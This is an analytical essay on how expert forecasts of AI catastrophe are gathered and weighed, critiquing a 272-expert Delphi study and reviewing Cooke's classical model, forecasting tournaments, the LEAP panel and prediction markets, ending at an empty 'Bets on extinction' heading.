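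The team defined a catastrophe as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The financial threshold is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, so a costly wave of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone. The team first set it at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already caused that much damage each year. They concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

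The low threshold makes the results hard to compare with other estimates. The team cites forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but in at least one of them, an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe.

For each risk, panellists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for business as usual and once for a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

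| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

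These are averages, and an average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that one person in five said 50% and the rest said zero. The team reports that panellists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. It also set no consensus threshold for severity, arguing that such thresholds don't suit probability distributions. That choice is reasonable, but it means that the study's most quoted result doesn't meet any definition of consensus the study set.

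The team did define consensus for two other sets of ratings, on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The main text requires at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. A supplement gives the second figure as more than 50%. If 92% of ratings were within one point of the median and 55% were exactly on it, the panel would have reached consensus under the supplement's definition but not under the main text's.

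Agreement was strongest about the extremes. Panellists reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those at "moderately vulnerable". This agreement is more impressive than it looks because the consensus rule was harder to meet at the top of the scale, where only two of the five options lie within a point of the median.

### How people joined and left the panel

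To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as AI governance or safety, or at least three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. Of the panelists, 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years. A machine-learning researcher who had never worked on AI risk because they considered it overblown would probably not have qualified. The panel represents specialists in AI risk, as the team says in its limitations section, but the phrase "272 AI experts" suggests a broader group.

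The team recruited panellists by emailing people from its own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public self-nomination form, and approaching others through professional networks. It could track only the first two routes. It invited 826 people through them, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. If those 163 include everyone who joined by those routes, the other 109 panellists (40% of the panel) came through routes with no known response rate.

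Panellists then chose which risks to rate, based on what they knew about. The number claiming expertise in a risk ranged from 34, for environmental harm, to 163. Letting panellists choose keeps out uninformed guesses, but the team accepts that they may have been particularly worried about their own specialities. When all 272 panellists could pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, no risk was picked by more than 27% of them. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among these concerns but only 20th for severity.

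Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds and 58 (21%) did not. This dropout could hardly have produced the highest figures. If the 21.5% average for dangerous capabilities covered only people who finished, and a fifth of that risk's raters had dropped out and would all have said zero, the average including them would still be about 17%. Non-response at the start could matter much more. If the 163 tracked recruits also averaged 21.5%, and the other 663 people invited would have averaged about 7%, the average for all 826 would be only 10%.

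In the later rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings and the anonymous comments, with a summary above them. An example in the supplement is labelled "AI-Generated Summary of Expert Comments", so a language model had some of the influence a facilitator normally has, although panellists could also open the full comments. Some argued with what they read, including one who was surprised that more people did not see the arts and recreation sector as highly exposed to toxic content.

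The team also pre-filled each panelist's earlier ratings. This saved time and probably reduced conformity, since keeping an answer took no effort, but it may also have made opinions look more settled than they were. The methods section describes optional written reasons in the first round, so panelists who left after that round may still have passed on some of theirs.

Authorship may have affected who took part. The paper has 188 authors, and Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, identifies five of them as the core research team. Up to 183 panellists, about two-thirds of the panel, therefore became authors. Others appear in the acknowledgements or chose to stay anonymous. One contributor, quoted in Berkman Klein's *Priority AI risks* (2026), equated taking part with authorship by calling himself "one of 272 co-authors".

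The team's account of recruitment doesn't mention any offer of authorship or payment, so the effect of such an offer is unknown. Glenn did offer a reward of this kind, promising in his invitation to list everyone who responded in the report unless they asked not to be. If the MIT and Queensland panellists knew that they could be authors, this probably encouraged them to stay for all three rounds. It would also have appealed most to people who were happy to put their names to a warning. A panellist who had rated every risk near zero would have had to decide whether to sign a paper that calls for "urgent, concrete action".

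The team argues that collecting answers anonymously limited the influence of individual interests. Anonymity stops panellists from deferring to a powerful colleague, but someone with a stake in the result can still give an answer that suits them.

### Adding up the 18 risks

If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance of happening by 2030, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, and the chance of at least one would be 85%. In the scenario with pragmatic efforts, where five risks stayed at 11% or 12% and the other 19 were at 5% or more, the same calculation gives at least 80%.

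The panel did not predict this, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as the team acknowledges. Some risks also cause others. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining the probabilities into one figure.

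Overlap between the risks can greatly reduce the chance that at least one becomes catastrophic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world handles AI badly. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of becoming catastrophic, and if it doesn't, none of them will. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 20%, rather than the 85% it would be if the risks were independent.

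The probability of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the probability of the most likely one. The panel's averages therefore imply a probability of at least 21.5% by 2030, however much the risks overlap. A reader who finds that too high for five years has a reason to doubt the individual estimates too. The team did not ask for this combined probability, and nobody can calculate it from the answers because panellists rated only the risks they had chosen. A future panel could ask every member to estimate it.

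The overlap also weakens the argument from the number of risks. In the press release, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% probability across so many areas. But the number of areas depends partly on how finely the list divides them. If the team had merged weapons with dangerous capabilities, the headline would have had one risk fewer, even though the actual danger would have been the same.

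### Whether Delphi makes groups more accurate

Nobody can yet score those forecasts, so the evidence on accuracy comes from other topics. In 1968 RAND ran ten experiments in which students at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to roughly 350 almanac-style questions. Face-to-face discussion usually made the groups' estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback usually improved them.

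Feedback can improve a panel's average when the panellists who are guessing revise their answers and those who know the answer don't. Suppose the correct answer is 20. Three panellists know this and seven guess 40, so the first average is 34. The guessers then move halfway towards the average, to 37, which lowers the average to 31.9. If the correct answer had been 40 and the three who didn't move had merely been stubborn, the same revisions would have taken the group further from the truth. So the method depends on knowledgeable panellists being more confident, which is more plausible for almanac facts than for the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

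Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the studies that tested the method. Delphi did better than statistical groups in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. In a statistical group, researchers combine the answers of people who never interact. Delphi did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, worse in one, and tied in two.

If Delphi made no difference, a result at least as one-sided as 12 to 2 would occur about once in 77 tries, but one at least as one-sided as 5 to 1 would occur more than once in five. Counting studies this way ignores differences in their quality, and journals may have been more likely to publish successes. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods, so its advantage may come from having any sensible structure.

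*Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that there are few validation studies and many leave out the conditions of the experiment, making it hard to know which parts of the procedure help, and when. Success stories from business have the same weakness. McKiernan (2007) cites a case in which a Delphi panel forecast the first two years of a new product's sales to within 4–5%, compared with errors of 10–15% for quantitative methods and about 20% for unstructured forecasts. This is a single case, and people are more likely to write about a forecast that worked.

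The harshest criticism came from RAND, where Delphi originated. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended replacing it with rigorous questionnaires and experiments, except perhaps for generating ideas informally. Olaf Helmer, who had helped develop the method, replied that the attack rested almost entirely on misconceptions.

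The experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed suggest that Sackman's verdict on Delphi was too severe for questions whose answers can be checked. His verdict still holds for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because no study has shown that repeated rounds make those forecasts more accurate. Panels could at least score experts on test questions, which would show whether those who keep their estimates between rounds know more than those who change them.

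### What agreement after several rounds is worth

On a factual question, a panel's final average deserves somewhat more trust than its first-round average. On a question like human extinction, how much weight the agreement deserves depends on why panellists changed their estimates. If 20 panellists lowered their estimates because one of them pointed out a flaw in a well-known experiment, a reader can check the flaw, and the new figure is better than the old one. But if they did so only because they saw a histogram of the group's answers, the first-round answers are a better record of what they think.

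The final answers should also count as fewer independent opinions than the first ones, because everyone has read the same comments. An organiser can test how much of the agreement came from the feedback by randomly splitting her recruits into two panels that never see each other's answers. If both panels start with a similar spread and end near 5%, the arguments probably produced the agreement. If one ends at 4% and the other at 14%, the members of each panel have mostly been following one another.

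Disagreement that lasts through every round can be more informative than agreement. Panellists who still differ after reading each other's reasons are less likely to have misread the question or missed an obvious fact. In the study of 272 experts, the widest disagreements about severity concerned the probability of catastrophe. They remained after three rounds, but a headline that gives only the average omits them.

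## Scoring experts on questions that have answers

A Delphi organiser can see which experts change their answers between rounds, but not whether those who keep their answers know more than the rest. To find out, she can add questions whose answers she already knows, then give more weight to the experts who do well on them. These scores are a better basis for weighting than reputation, which was only weakly related to accuracy when Burgman's team tested it.

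The best-known way to do this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix based on Cooke's courses for NASA and other organisations, lists studies that applied the model to melting ice sheets, the global burden of disease and information security.

### Cooke's classical model, step by step

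1. The organiser collects test questions from the experts' own field. She knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each test question and each real question, every expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
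3. She checks where the true answers to the test questions fell and gives each expert a calibration score.
4. She measures how narrow each expert's ranges were and gives each expert an information score.
5. She multiplies the two scores. Anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff gets a weight of zero, and she rescales the other weights to add up to 100%.
6. For each real question, she averages the experts' probabilities using those weights.

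If an expert's ranges are accurate, then out of 20 true answers, about one should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The organiser measures how far the actual pattern is from this one:

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares, and ln is the natural logarithm. The calibration score is the probability that someone with perfectly accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. With N test questions, that is roughly the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I.

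An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which is why the model also has an information score:

information = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/q₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/q₄)

The organiser first sets a full range for each question, which covers everyone's answers plus a margin. Each q value is the share of that range that falls in one of the expert's four intervals. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the full range scores zero, and narrower ranges score higher.

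Suppose Ann, Ben and Dana answer 20 test questions. Each centres their ranges on the middle of the full range, but Ann's ranges cover 60% of it, Ben's 30% and Dana's 10%.

| Expert | True answers in each interval, from lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 31% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Dana | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0% |

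Dana's ranges should have contained 18 of the 20 answers but contained only 10, which is almost impossible to explain by bad luck. Ben's ranges missed four answers when two misses were expected. That could easily be chance, so his calibration score stays fairly high, and his narrower ranges give him more than twice Ann's weight.

If Ann then puts the chance of an event at 10%, Ben at 20% and Dana at 90%, the equally weighted average is 40% and the performance-weighted average is 17%.

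The weights can depend on very few answers. If Ben had missed six questions instead of four, with three on each side, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and his weight would have fallen from 69% to 27%.

### Adding discussion: IDEA and SHELF

Cooke's experts can work without meeting. In a chapter for an OECD project on AI and human skills, Baret, Révai and colleagues describe two other methods that bring experts together.

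IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate, resembles a short Delphi with scoring added. Experts first answer the test questions and the real questions alone. They then discuss their first estimates with a facilitator, mainly to make sure everyone understands the questions the same way. Afterwards each expert answers the real questions again in private, and the organiser combines these second answers using performance weights.

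The Sheffield framework, known as SHELF, relies on discussion instead of scores. Experts write down their own judgments, then a facilitator helps them agree on a single probability distribution that reflects what an impartial observer might reasonably conclude after hearing them all, even if their own beliefs still differ. The method suits complicated questions and small groups with different backgrounds. But a forceful member or a careless facilitator can sway the result, and nobody has tested whether the most persuasive member is also the most accurate.

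Baret and colleagues used a modified Delphi, rather than either method, for most of their own studies of what AI can do. Experts completed a survey, attended a three-hour online meeting, and were then invited to revise their survey answers. None did, though many had explained during the meeting how they would change their ratings. An organiser using IDEA could avoid this by collecting the second answers before the meeting ends. Baret and colleagues also warn that valid performance weights are hard to obtain and that testing may alienate experts. An eminent professor who dislikes being tested may decline to take part, which would be another selection effect.

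### Whether the weights work on new questions

Performance weights look good when the organiser judges them on the same test questions used to set them. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that this is unfair, because the weights already favour whoever happened to do well on those questions. He reanalysed 14 earlier studies, leaving out one test question at a time, setting the weights using the others, and checking the combined forecast for the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win in nine or more of the 14 about one time in five.

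Clemen's test may have been unfair in the other direction, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast being checked. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) instead took 62 studies and tried every way of dividing each study's test questions into a set for calculating weights and a set for checking them. They found that performance weights did better overall.

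Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 newer studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to check them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. When tested on the same questions used to set them, they did better in 32 of the 33, so Clemen was right that the usual comparison overstated their advantage.

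The advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated. The overall score multiplies informativeness by calibration, so the performance-weighted forecasts still scored higher overall. A planner who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges from equal weighting.

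Performance weights therefore deserve some trust when the test questions resemble the real ones. For an ice sheet, the organiser can ask about recent measurements of the same glaciers. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, note that statistical models may fail when data is sparse or changing fast, which is when people turn to experts. Good test questions are also scarcest in those conditions, because there is little history to draw on.

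### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this problem by asking the same people about both the near and the distant future. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

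The experts had volunteered for months of work on threats to humanity. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the tournament's report.

The tournament produced the two medians cited earlier for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100: 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Participants first answered alone, then debated in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. After four months, the experts' median was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Unlike many Delphi panellists, these participants did not simply drift towards the average, so their final answers probably reflect what they believed. The gap can't be mainly because participants hadn't encountered the opposing arguments.

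By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that these questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The two groups could therefore still have differed in accuracy on AI.

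On AI questions, the experts did better than the superforecasters, but still badly. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2022 the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, superforecasters gave AI advances that later occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

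These results weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Their records came mostly from geopolitical questions, and their skill did not carry over well to forecasting the pace of AI. But the results can't show that the experts' 3% is closer to the truth, because they cover only a handful of AI questions, which probably all depended on the same pace of progress.

### A standing panel of forecasters

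In June 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy.

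Murphy and colleagues wanted prominent people whom a policymaker would likely consult, so they built lists of leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | People on the lists | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

These 280 people are 7% of those listed. Others joined through routes such as recommendations from people already invited.

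LEAP's organisers published a comparison of participants and invitees on a trait closely related to opinion, which few surveys can offer. People with ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone whose work focused on AI safety, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of participants. They were about 2.4 times as likely to join as other invitees. Staff at top AI companies made up 18% of invitees and 8% of participants, so they were about 40% as likely to join as everyone else invited.

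Murphy and colleagues then reweighted the answers so that both shares were close to those among invitees, and the results barely changed. This is reassuring about the first three surveys, which were mostly about topics like benchmarks, electricity and AI at work. Ties to effective altruism could affect answers about catastrophe more. Weighting also can't correct for people who joined because they found the subject exciting, whatever their affiliations.

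The four groups of experts rarely gave very different answers. That is surprising, because academics and safety researchers in Field's survey disagreed sharply about whether the risks were overstated. The groups in LEAP may have given similar answers partly because it asks for measurable forecasts, and partly because economists who agree to forecast AI every month are unlike most economists.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the number of surveys completed by experts fell 23% between the first survey and the second, but only 4% between the second and third. To keep dropouts from distorting trends, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) follows 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first survey and the eighth, nine months later. They rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.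 The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

In that eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050. For this question, AGI had to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

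The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, was about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity:

| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts and superforecasters gave closer estimates for a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing one by 2050 at 70%, higher than the median expert's 62% and the public's 35%.

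### A percentage that was not a probability

To turn the last table into a single estimate, a reader needs to know how likely rapid progress is. The survey behind LEAP's first report did not measure this. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid", over "slow" or "moderate", as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The report presented the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer.

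titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why this matters, and credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the mistake. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it is, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. Her best forecast of the share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%, or 34%, although she believes rapid progress is only 20% likely.

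The calculation can also be reversed to find the chance of rapid progress that an average answer implies. An average answer of 23% would imply only about a 4% chance if everyone reasoned like her about the panel, and a 23% chance if they thought the panel would always judge correctly and unanimously. If they expected only 60% of panellists to recognise rapid progress and 5% to see it where there was none, the same answer would imply a 33% chance.

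Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress by mistake, and at least one superforecaster admitted to doing so. The 23% therefore mixes answers to at least two questions. Bouchard also objected to the "slow" scenario, which already included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. A panellist who expected less had no suitable option.

The institute corrected the report in November 2025. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the question, arguing that forecasts of the panel's verdict can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. Both arguments are reasonable, but the 23% was the figure most likely to make headlines. titotal suggests first asking experts for their own probability, then adding a question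 that can be scored.

### How the forecasts fared

By late 2026, enough forecasts could be checked against outcomes to compare several groups. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through social media posts and a newsletter from the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. The group was a poor sample of expert opinion. Most had no more than five years' experience in AI, half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

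In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts from a wider range of people. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

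| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same, end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 62% | 82% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 88% | 80.9% |
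| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| The same for OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 2% | About 0.6% |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers in ESPAI 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

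The last forecast comes from the 2024 edition of ESPAI, whose results AI Impacts has now posted. The researchers' median was about 28 years too late. LEAP's experts had done somewhat better, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Todd, also on the LEAP panel, had given only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

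In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

The volunteers' accuracy on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. The best score was 2% when their survey opened, but OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24% before everyone had answered. Even so, this badly unrepresentative group forecast most benchmarks more accurately than many better-selected groups did.

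Todd's ranking deserves some caution because company leaders make many public statements, mostly without probabilities, and their score depends on which ones a reviewer chooses and how generously the reviewer reads them. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which nobody can score without a definition of intelligence. Todd also had a stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the comparison includes Todd's own failures, and most of the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts had numbers and dates.

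Progress was faster than expected only in some areas. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026, and Todd agrees that they were right.

### What a good record is worth

Forecasts of different benchmarks are not separate tests of skill. If AI advances faster than expected, scores in maths, coding and hacking rise together, and someone who expected fast progress is right about all of them. The formula for the effective number of independent opinions also applies to questions: 20 questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as two unrelated questions.

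Cooke's calibration score treats test questions as unrelated, so it would exaggerate the evidence against an expert whose errors share a cause. If an expert underestimated the pace of AI, the correct answers to all 20 test questions might be above the expert's high estimates. The model would count this one mistake as 20 separate failures and reduce the expert's weight to zero.

Rewarding such a record could also change an estimate of catastrophe without good reason. Suppose 50 forecasters always expect fast progress, 50 always expect slow progress, and none has any skill. The fast group puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the slow group at 2%, for an average of 11%. If an organiser gives all the weight to whichever group proves accurate over the next few years, she will report 20% after fast progress or 2% after slow progress, even though no one has shown any ability to foresee a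 catastrophe.

Some evidence suggests that the AI Digest volunteers' good scores reflected more than a lucky outlook. They overestimated SWE-bench results and public concern, and underestimated revenue and hacking. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but Epoch AI found the two groups about equally accurate, with the more cautious group slightly ahead. If boldness alone had produced good scores that year, the bolder group should have scored higher.

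A good record of forecasting the speed of AI progress should still affect estimates of catastrophe somewhat, and LEAP's table gives a rough idea of how much. A reader might accept the experts' 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and ignore the cases in between. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, the overall risk by 2100 is about 3.6%. If forecasters with excellent records persuade the reader to raise that chance to 80%, the risk rises to 8.4%. This large change depends on the 2% and the 10%, which no benchmark can test. Someone who thinks catastrophe is just as unlikely when progress is rapid can accept every forecast of speed without changing their estimate of the risk.

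Forecasts about danger were less accurate than those about benchmarks. The AI Digest volunteers predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, and OpenAI's ratings measure what its models can do, not the harm they cause. But these questions are more closely related to catastrophe than maths tests are, so they are better for identifying people who can forecast it.

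An organiser who wants to score experts on AI risk should choose test questions that people of every outlook could get wrong. About half should be questions on which people who expected fast change would probably have guessed too high, such as those about job losses or public alarm. Others should cover steps on the way to a disaster, including serious incidents, failures of safety measures, and government responses. The deadlines should be short because Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years.

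A question's wording also has to specify in advance what counts. In the ninth survey, LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count under the question's rules because the models had already been released.

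## Using prediction markets and open forecasting sites

Participants in a prediction market set the weight of their own forecasts by deciding how much to bet, whereas an organiser who scores experts has to choose the test questions and calculate the weights. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest markets, use real money. Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus users post probabilities without staking anything.

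### How a price comes to stand for a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects the contract to pay 60 cents on average, so she expects to gain by buying at 50 cents or selling at 70. Trading moves the price until buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

A prediction market's price only roughly matches traders' average belief. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) describes a simple market where everyone has the same budget and bets all of it on whichever side looks profitable. The price settles at the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. If 40% of traders put the chance at 90% and the rest put it at 30%, a $1 contract trades at 40 cents, although the average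 belief is 54%. Traders who dislike risk would bet only part of their money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a result that under one standard form of risk aversion, the price equals the average belief weighted by budget, which here would be 54 cents.

Self-selection is meant to help a prediction market. People who know more have a reason to bet more, and people who are wrong lose money to them, whereas the keenest respondents to a survey can distort its result without losing anything. A trader who keeps paying 50 cents for $1 contracts that pay out 40% of the time loses an average of 10 cents on each, and soon has less to bet. A well-informed minority may be enough to make prices accurate. Page and Clemen cite research in which a small group of active traders, who behaved more rationally than the others, mostly determined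 the prices.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) offers some evidence that an unrepresentative group of traders doesn't necessarily bias a market's prices. In 2024, traders were much younger and more often male than American voters, and a disproportionate share of their trading came from Democratic-voting areas with many political donors. Yet prices showed no obvious bias in the direction those traits would suggest.

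Elections suit prediction markets unusually well because they attract varied traders and plenty of money, have clear rules for deciding the winner, and are settled within months. Questions about AI often fail several of these conditions. When traders think alike, nobody bets against a mistake they share, and when there is too little money in the market, correcting a wrong price isn't worth the effort. Unclear wording makes people bet on how the site will interpret the question, and a distant payout lets mistaken traders keep their influence for years.

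### A dollar in 20 years

At 5% interest, about 38 cents grows to $1 in 20 years, so a contract that pays $1 in 20 years if an event with a 60% chance happens is worth 60% of 38 cents today, or about 23 cents. A reader who took that price for a probability would underestimate the chance by 37 percentage points.

On most exchanges there might be no trade, because the two sides together have to put up the full dollar the winner receives. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, is worth about 15 cents, and their combined offers would come to only 38 cents.

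In Page and Clemen's model, people stay out of a prediction market when they expect to earn more by saving their money. If $1 in savings grows to b dollars by the time a contract pays, and the contract's price is p, people bet on the event only if they think its probability is above p × b. They bet against it only if they think the probability that it won't happen is above (1 − p) × b. With a price of 50 cents, a three-year wait and 5% interest, anyone whose estimate is between 42% and 58% does better by not trading. At that rate savings double in about 14 years, so over that period even two people certain of opposite outcomes would do no better by betting 50 cents against each other than by saving the money.

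Kalshi began paying interest on open bets in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. Maresca tested the effect of interest in simulated two-year markets with language models as traders, and found that it raised the share of wealth the traders invested from 17% to 62%. People may not behave like those models, and neither policy was old enough to test on long-running real markets. The rates are also close to those on savings accounts, so someone who would otherwise buy stocks still has a reason not to bet.

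When a contract takes years to pay out, traders have especially little reason to correct the price of an unlikely event. Suppose a contract on a major AI accident within five years trades at 5 cents, and the true chance is 3%. Someone betting against it ties up 95 cents for an expected gain of 2 cents, or about 2% over five years. The price can therefore stay too high even if every trader knows it.

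### Bets on extinction

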